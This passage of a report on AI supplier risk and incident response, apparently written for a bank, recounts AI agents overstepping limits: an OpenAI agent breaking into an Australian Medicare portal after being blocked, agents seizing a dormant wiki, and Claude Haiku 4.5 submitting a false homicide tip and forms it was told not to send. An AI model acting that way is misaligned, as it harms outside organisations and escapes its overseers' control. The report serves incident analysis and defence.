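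OpenAI faced similar pressure, according to Reuters' sources, who say that staff warned its leaders about lax security for years and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. One source says OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. When announcing the suit, the attorney general blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a culture that puts growth before safety. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California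 AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff often know about a weakness before their managers do, but they will report it only if they think it is safe to do so. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the company's technical contact with METR, the outside investigator.

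OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI has not published the details. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and reports its statement that its work requires a high degree of trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* adds that, according to the company, the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside safety group.

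The investigation followed a press report on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, reports that investigators examined the researchers' phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for such use, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

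The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak was told in a meeting that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he says communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. The proposal asked developers not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help with the investigation, denies leaking confidential information to the press.

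OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, that she asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier, and that it never did. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported this at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts by Korbak and Wang. Korbak says he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Wang warns that other staff will now hesitate to raise concerns.

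Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence OpenAI has kept private. A company may have good reasons to keep such evidence confidential, including the employees' privacy. Working on safety also doesn't exempt anyone from the company's rules. But colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell what is still allowed, and may stop talking to auditors altogether. OpenAI could reduce that harm by giving each person the reasons in writing and letting someone outside the management chain review the evidence.

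Clearer rules would have helped under either account. If Wang's access had expired when her recruiting work ended, she couldn't have opened the email. Korbak wants companies to tell staff exactly how they may deal with auditors. Such a rule should name the approved channels, the topics that are off limits and a person who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day. Anthropic's agreement with METR settles part of this by directing employees to share information except in listed categories, such as model architectures.

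## Preparing to lose a supplier

A company whose staff follow every rule can still suddenly lose its AI system if a supplier stops providing part of it. The bank's assistant would stop working if the laboratory's data centre failed, the laboratory went bankrupt, or a government ordered it to withdraw the model. The bank can't prevent these events, but it can plan its response beforehand.

### How suppliers drop out

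Outages can spread through suppliers that a customer has never heard of. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud failed for several hours in much of the world. Google blamed new code that lacked both proper error handling and a way to turn it on gradually. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, kept part of a central data store on Google's cloud, so the failure also affected many customers who had probably never bought anything from Google. Cloudflare reported that every request to Workers AI, its service for running AI models, failed during the resulting outage of almost two and a half hours.

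Retirement is easier to plan for because laboratories usually give months of notice before switching off an old model. Insolvency may come with little warning. Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to help build apps and was backed by Microsoft, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency proceedings. If the bank's labelling firm became insolvent, the bank could lose its labels unless it had its own copy.

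A supplier can also stay in business but change its terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut costs for some users, adjusted its safety interventions and added privacy safeguards for business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), lists the model in a category with additional rules on data retention, safety review and access. If the bank has promised its customers that no supplier will store their messages, it may be unable to use a better and cheaper model until it finds a way to keep that promise.

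### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to immediately suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

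The government feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models by getting round their safeguards with unusual prompts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It objected to recalling a widely used model over one narrow potential jailbreak, and warned that treating other companies' models the same way would essentially halt new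 releases by all leading developers.

Outsiders can't fully judge the dispute. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, and Anthropic itself made the comparison with other models. If that comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic could not tell customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft when it would return there.

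The returning model also came with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. A customer who had tested Fable 5 on 11 June therefore needed to test it again in July.

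The research firm Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that the withdrawal probably did little damage to businesses, because few had built a three-day-old model into their products. The same order six months later could have stopped many more services. It would have affected the bank in any case, because most of a European company's staff are foreign nationals under US law. Switching to another American laboratory might not have helped, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

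### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also leave a model running but forbid some customers to use it. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

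On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

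The government's reasons changed during the litigation. Its first risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered, but the government later backed away from that claim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On appeal, the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break the company's terms. It feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

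The two courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws differ. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. It also found that the law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not one. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Unlike the California court, it found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

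A permanent injunction blocks the designation that the California court rejected, while the other remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

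Defence contractors may have to find out where they use Claude, report it and stop using it for Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says that Claude may be part of an accounting program or another firm's software, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers such indirect uses. Some contractors may therefore remove Anthropic's products entirely. Contractors have to remove the products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

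The bank sells nothing to the Pentagon, but its fine-tuning contractor might. If that contractor gave up Claude to keep a defence customer, the bank would have to find another contractor or another model.

### What availability figures leave out

Suppliers of online services often promise availability as a percentage of the year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 of them. If the bank's assistant needs three such services at once, and they fail independently, its availability is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.7%.

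Alternatives, by contrast, raise availability. Suppose the bank can use either of two models, each available 99% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or 0.01%, so the bank has a working model 99.99% of the time. But if both run on one cloud with 99.9% availability, the bank also loses service whenever that cloud fails, and availability falls to 0.9999 × 0.999, or about 99.89%.

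| Arrangement | Availability | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three necessary suppliers at 99.9% each | 99.7% | 26 hours |
| Two independent alternatives at 99% each | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| The same two alternatives on one cloud at 99.9% | 99.89% | 9.6 hours |
| Two independent alternatives, with a switch that fails one time in ten | 99.89% | 9.5 hours |

The last row assumes that when the switch fails, the bank must wait until the main model is back. An unreliable switch can therefore cause as much downtime as a shared cloud, even if both models work well.

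These figures describe ordinary technical failures. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, as much downtime as a service with 99.9% availability would accumulate in 49 years. The bank can't estimate the likelihood of such an order from a supplier's past record, so it should plan for a long outage separately instead of adding it to the percentages.

### Preparing the switch

The bank's supplier map shows who provides each component. The bank also needs to check which cloud, login service and country each possible substitute depends on, and compare these with its main model's dependencies.

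| Event | Older model from the same laboratory | Another US laboratory on the same cloud | Downloaded model on the bank's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's service fails | No help | Works | Works |
| Shared cloud fails | No help | No help | Works |
| Laboratory becomes insolvent | No help | Works | Works |
| Government withdraws one new model | Works, as in June 2026 | Works | Works |
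| Government restricts advanced US models abroad | May work | May not work | Works if the bank already has the file |

Next, the bank sets a tolerable outage for each task. The limit might be five minutes for freezing a stolen card and two days for answering questions about fees. These limits may show that some tasks don't need a second model. For example, a button on the website can freeze a card without AI, so it will work whichever laboratory is down. The research firm Gartner advised affected customers in June to rank uses by how important they are, how far the AI acts on its own, whether its actions can be reversed and how much they depend on the particular model.

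For tasks that do need a model, the bank chooses and tests a substitute before any emergency. It also opens an account with the substitute's supplier, signs a contract and checks how many requests the supplier will accept. An account that allows 100 requests a minute is little use to a bank that needs 1,000, and the limit may be hard to raise when a large laboratory fails and many of its customers turn to the same few competitors. The bank may have to pay for reserved capacity.

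The bank should keep everything it needs for the switch in ordinary files on storage that neither supplier runs. This includes the system prompt, the test questions with their correct answers, and the descriptions of what the assistant may do in the bank's systems. The bank usually can't take a fine-tuned version of the laboratory's model elsewhere, but it can use the 20,000 labelled conversations to fine-tune another model. It must therefore get a complete copy of the labels before the contractor deletes its own, 30 days after delivery. Its contracts should also allow it to reuse the labels with a different supplier.

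Finally, the bank can rehearse losing its supplier. Once a quarter, an engineer could block the connection to the main model during a quiet hour and measure how long the assistant takes to recover. If that takes 40 minutes because only one person knows the password, the bank has found the problem with little disruption. Between rehearsals, the bank can send 2% of the simplest questions to the substitute, which quickly reveals an expired key or an unpaid bill. The connecting software can make switching models easier because it translates requests for different laboratories. But both models then depend on it, so the bank also needs a direct route to the substitute in case a malicious update forces the bank to shut that software down.

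### Why a model is harder to replace than a server

If a server fails, an engineer can start the same program on another one and expect the same results, but a replacement language model will respond differently to the same prompt. It may give longer answers, refuse harmless questions or send a card-freezing request in a format that the bank's system can't read.

As with a retrained model, an overall score can hide these differences. Suppose both models answer 291 of the bank's 300 test questions correctly. If they have only four of their nine mistakes in common, the substitute makes five new ones. One might be telling a customer that a stolen card is frozen when it isn't. The engineer has to read each new mistake and decide whether the bank can accept it.

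The bank must also repeat its safety tests on the substitute, which may be vulnerable to prompt injections that the main model resists. If a full round of tests takes three weeks, the bank must finish it before the main model becomes unavailable to meet a two-day limit. The tests must be repeated whenever either model changes, so two models that are each updated four times a year require eight rounds a year.

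A limited emergency mode reduces this work. The substitute could answer questions about fees and opening hours but could not access accounts or freeze cards. The bank would still test the substitute's answers and resistance to manipulation, but a mistake could do less harm.

Some suppliers switch models automatically, as Anthropic does when it passes Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Gartner advised customers not to rely on such defaults and to pause any work that can't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. For the bank, a clear message that the assistant is unavailable is better than an answer from a model it has never tested.

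### Open-weight models as a fallback

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Once the bank has a copy, the developer can't switch the model off, raise its price or change its behaviour. The bank can also use one version for years, so its test results stay valid for longer.

In return, the bank takes over work that a laboratory normally does. It has to buy or rent suitable computers, fix security flaws in the software that runs the model, restrict access and watch for misuse. It must also check the file's origin before using it. The bank's copy does not change, so if researchers discover an easy jailbreak, the bank has to add its own filter or move to a newer model. A regulator could also forbid banks to use a model from a particular country, even if the bank already has a working copy.

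Suppose standby computers cost €60,000 a year and a quarter of an engineer's time costs another €30,000. If the assistant saves the bank €5,000 a day, losing it for 18 days would cost €90,000, so the standby system would pay for itself only if the bank expected such a loss every year. Companies that can't function without the model, or that can't send their data to an outside supplier anyway, have stronger reasons to pay for a standby system.

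The bank could instead store the tested model with written set-up instructions and rent computers from a second cloud only when it needs them. If storage and two rehearsals a year cost €5,000 and starting the model takes two days, this would save €80,000 in an 18-day withdrawal. Ignoring the rent, it would be worth the money if the bank expected one such event in 16 years. A second hosted model would start faster and is better for short outages, but the stored one would still be available if a government restricted both laboratories.

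## Detecting, reporting and repairing failures

With a tested substitute, the bank can switch off a faulty assistant and still serve its customers, but somebody first has to notice the fault. News reports usually give only the total length of an incident, such as "almost three months", which doesn't show how long each stage took. Splitting the time into four intervals helps to find the weak process: from the start of the failure to its detection, from detection to containment (when the failure can do no more harm), from containment to notice (when the people affected hear about it), and from notice to verified repair (when someone has checked that the fix works).

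### What lengthens each interval

Detection is slow when nobody monitors AI systems, or when people monitor only the ones they already worry about. OpenAI noticed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Two other cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 had gone unnoticed for 10 and 22 days, judging by the dates in Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

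Containment takes too long when the person who knows about the failure has no authority to stop the system. Reporting is delayed when nobody has decided who is responsible for it, when staff wait for the whole story before telling anyone, or when the company defines an incident too narrowly. OpenAI officials knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 but chose not to disclose it, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* in The Business Times. OpenAI later said the episode wasn't a security incident. A repair may never be finished if a team closes the ticket just because a colleague says the work is done.

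The intervals can also overlap or change order. If the weakness is in another organisation's system, only that organisation can fix it, so it needs to hear about the problem at once.

Telling people late about a failure can harm them even after the failure has been contained. Suppose the bank's assistant tells 40 customers a day that they have 60 days to dispute a card payment, when the card network allows only 30. The bank notices after 30 days, corrects the assistant two days later and takes another ten days to write to the customers. By then, 42 days have passed since the first wrong answer. If the customers asked on the day they paid, the 480 who asked in the first 12 days have missed the deadline. If the bank had written to customers within one day of correcting the assistant, that number would have been 120.

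### xAI's exposed key

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI had published a private key on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which appeared to have learned from data belonging to SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for such leaks, sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later.

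GitGuardian then warned xAI's security team directly. The team told GitGuardian to submit the problem through the company's bug-bounty programme, but the repository disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. The earlier warning, sent to a single employee, had achieved nothing in two months, though it is unclear whether the employee read it. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the repository was removed but not that xAI revoked the key. Anyone who had already copied the key could have kept using it until xAI revoked it.

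### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. When an Australian government portal with Medicare statistics blocked its access to some data, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. The portal held aggregate figures rather than patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

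Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the agency. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the total as 84 days instead of 83 because it combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.

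ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". A full account takes time, but a first warning needed only the name of the portal and the fact that an agent had got in. During the delay, anyone else who found the flaw could have given the server instructions in the same way. By 14 September, three days after reading the email, the agency was working on a repair. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, that work could have started about four weeks earlier.

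The agency also had weaknesses. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI had sent its email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. It arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and the security team found it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, during what the agency called a daily sweep. Staff began to validate the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

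### The false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In the form, the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

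Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and ended the automated test. It notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. A Japanese report, ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, gives the date as 8 October, the day the two sides met. The police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Anderson (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

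The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Nearly nine-tenths of that delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. ITmedia explains that Anthropic's July review at first focused on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, and only later covered tests that used real websites, such as this one. Reporting the tip as soon as Anthropic knew about it would have saved at most nine days, so the company had more to gain from checking this kind of test while it was running.

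| | xAI key | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure begins | By 2 March 2025 | 19 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Company learns of it | Alert to an employee on 2 March, to the security team on 30 April | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Containment | Repository gone within hours of the second alert; revocation unconfirmed | OpenAI found no sign of continuing access | Test ended on 28 September |
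| Notice to the affected organisation | The leak was xAI's own | 10 September | 7 October |
| Repair | Unconfirmed | Agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and was already strengthening the portal | Anthropic added a validation step to future tests |

### Why repairs are often incomplete

The security company CloudSEK warns, according to Business Standard, that credentials copied by a malicious package can remain usable for weeks or months after the package is gone. Unit 42, a security research team cited in the same article, has found thieves using stolen keys to resell access to AI models. Some companies ran up millions of dollars in charges before they discovered the theft. An alert when a key's daily spending doubles would reveal such use much sooner than the monthly bill.

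The March attack on LiteLLM may have resulted from an incomplete repair. Earlier that month, attackers had stolen credentials from Aqua Security, which maintains the Trivy scanner. Xakep reports that Aqua detected the theft and replaced credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access and used it to spread malicious versions of Trivy.

In August 2026, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined credentials stolen through LiteLLM in March. One company told Beaumont that it had replaced all its credentials long ago, but Beaumont tried the stolen ones and found that nearly all still worked. Xakep does not name the company but quotes Beaumont's description of it as one of the largest US technology firms. The case shows that even a firm with ample money and expertise can wrongly believe it has finished replacing stolen credentials, though it doesn't show how common the problem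 is.

An engineer replacing a key can easily install the new one everywhere and close the ticket while the old one still works, because many services allow several keys at once. Staff may also leave a key active because nobody knows which program uses it and they fear causing an outage. A thief may have used a stolen key to create a second one, which still works after the first is revoked.

The more credentials an infected computer held, the more likely staff are to miss one when replacing them. If it held 40 and staff have a 98% chance of replacing each one properly, the chance that they replace all 40 properly is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so it is more likely than not that at least one old credential still works.

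### A response procedure

The bank needs a shared route for outside warnings, and several people should be able to read them. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* lists a public form for security flaws, bug-bounty programmes and an email address for safety problems. Automatic alerts about leaked keys should go to the same team as well as to the employee concerned. If a warning arrives by another route, staff should pass it on instead of asking the finder to report it again. The bank can test these arrangements by having a friendly outsider send a harmless warning on a Friday evening.

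Someone on duty must also be able to stop the system without waiting for a manager. At OpenAI, monitors aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a central system called Control Room then stops the model within 35 seconds of the decision. If OpenAI meets all these targets, it will halt a dangerous run within about an hour of the concern arising.

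Both arrangements stop the model when there is doubt. The teams must pause if they can't explain an alert, and if Control Room breaks down, OpenAI's most advanced research models can't run until it recovers. The monitoring costs money because it adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored models need. The bank can manage with something simpler, such as a switch that lets the duty manager put the assistant into its emergency mode.

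Before anyone restarts or deletes anything, an engineer should copy the logs and the versions of the model, the prompt and the connecting software to storage that the affected system can't alter. If the bank deleted its ordinary logs after 30 days, it would have no records left of a failure that went unnoticed for 54 or 72 days. Keeping these logs for a year is safer, with customers' details removed where possible.

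To confirm that a stolen credential no longer works, a second person tries it on every service that used to accept it, using a harmless request such as asking for the account's name. That person records the time and the refusal, and looks for any new keys or accounts the thief may have created. The ticket stays open until they repeat the test a week later, in case someone has restored an old configuration.

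The bank should send affected parties a first warning within 24 hours, the same deadline it asks its suppliers to meet. It should tell them what happened, which system was involved, what they should do now and what it doesn't yet know, then phone to confirm that someone has read the message. Publication can wait for a fuller investigation. OpenAI's September 2026 framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models sets targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Without a separate deadline for private notice, the people with the most at stake may wait longest.

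Finally, after a review, the organisation should change the process that failed and check that the change would have prevented the incident. After the Philadelphia tip, a test browser that can't send forms to real websites would have been a more reliable fix than adding "do not submit forms" to the model's instructions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in another test, Anthropic had told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several forms anyway because it predicted that another confirmation page would appear.

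### Should reviews be blameless?

Many software companies hold blameless reviews, in which colleagues reconstruct a failure without looking for a culprit. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Google engineers, describes how reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had, and then ask why the wrong action looked right at the time.

The main argument for not punishing people who report their mistakes is that the person who made the mistake usually knows most about it. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for leaking a key may quietly delete the file and hope that nobody copied it, whereas one who expects help will report the leak within minutes. Similarly, pilots in the US who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or suspension, although this protection doesn't cover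 crimes or accidents.

Critics object that if a review blames nobody, nobody may feel obliged to change anything. The same failure then recurs, and reviewers again conclude that "the process" was at fault. Senior managers may benefit most, because a review that stops at the engineer's honest mistake does not identify who refused to pay for a key scanner. Outsiders such as the Philadelphia police also have a legitimate claim to an answer, and they would gain little from hearing that everyone at Anthropic had meant well.

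The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to what happens after the review. A company can decline to punish an honest mistake and still name one person who must complete the repair by a certain date, and tell the board if the repair is late. The company also needs to limit this protection from punishment. James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, proposed asking whether a similarly trained colleague might have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual will prevent little. Someone who hides a leak or switches off a safeguard for personal gain fails that test and should face a separate disciplinary process.

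A company's records can help it decide whether fear of reporting or weak accountability deserves more attention. If outsiders are the first to report most of the failures that staff must have known about, fear is probably the bigger problem. If staff report failures freely but half of the agreed repairs are overdue, the company needs firmer accountability.

### Legal duties in California and the EU

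California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
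- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

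A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

The EU AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In practice, the proposed delay to the rules for high-risk systems would postpone this duty too. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations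 fall into this category. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
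| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice for Article 55 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

On the published facts, SB 53 would not have required a report of either the Medicare breach or the Philadelphia tip, since neither caused injury or catastrophic harm. xAI's leak came before the law took effect. The Medicare breach comes closest to the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but the model was internal and the portal was outside the EU, so it is doubtful that the reporting duty applied. If it had, OpenAI's five-day reporting period would have ended on 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to the agency.

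All the fixed deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so they don't shorten the weeks before anyone notices. Under both laws, the reports go to authorities, and the incident rules generally don't require the developer to warn the organisation whose website its model has entered. Other laws may require this, especially if personal data has leaked. Otherwise, the bank depends on the notice clauses in its contracts, and it owes equally prompt notice to anyone its own assistant harms.

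## Judging whether the safeguards work

Under a notice clause, the bank learns only of failures that have already happened. Its managers, customers and regulators also want to know beforehand whether a safeguard will work. An assessor can sort the evidence into four grades: someone has written a rule, records show that staff follow it, a test shows that it works, and outcomes improve.

Revoking exposed credentials is a good safeguard to try this on. LiteLLM's staff knew in May 2026 which keys they had to revoke, but the master key still worked in October.

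### Four grades of evidence for one safeguard

Suppose the bank requires staff to revoke an exposed credential within one hour of the first alert, and a second person to confirm that it no longer works.

| Grade | What the assessor asks for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The rule, its owner, and a list of credentials with the programs that use them | Staff don't know the rule or ignore it |
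| Records | Last year's cases, with the times of the alert and the revocation, and the refusal that the second person saw | Nobody logged some of the leaks |
| Test | The results of surprise drills with a working key | The drills are easier than real leaks |
| Outcomes | How many exposed credentials still worked after an hour, and how many thieves used, before and after the rule | The numbers changed by chance or for another reason |

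The assessor should choose which cases to examine, starting from a source that the bank's staff don't control. If a company that scans public code sent the bank 14 alerts and the bank has tickets for only 11, the assessor should begin with the other three.

As a drill, the assessor can create a key that opens only an empty account, leave it in a public repository, and time how long it keeps working.

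Outcomes matter most to the bank but are the hardest to interpret. Suppose thieves used exposed credentials three times in the year before the rule and once in the year after. If the rule made no difference, each of the four thefts was equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance of at least three falling in the first year is 31%. Better detection can also make a good rule look bad, because the bank counts leaks it used to miss. The bank can learn more by counting something that happens often, such as old credentials that still work. Kevin Beaumont did this with credentials stolen through LiteLLM.

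The bank still needs the written rule even when test results are good. If the drills succeed only because one engineer watches the alerts day and night, the bank loses its safeguard when that engineer leaves.

A safeguard can also stop working properly without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic overlooked a gap in a classifier for eleven months. This led the company to revise its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Daily tests with a request the classifier should block, sent through every route that customers use, might have revealed such a gap much sooner.

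### Twenty drills without a failure

Suppose the bank runs 20 surprise drills and staff revoke the key in time in every drill. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)^20. For a failure rate of 14%, this is 0.86^20, or just under 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 14%.

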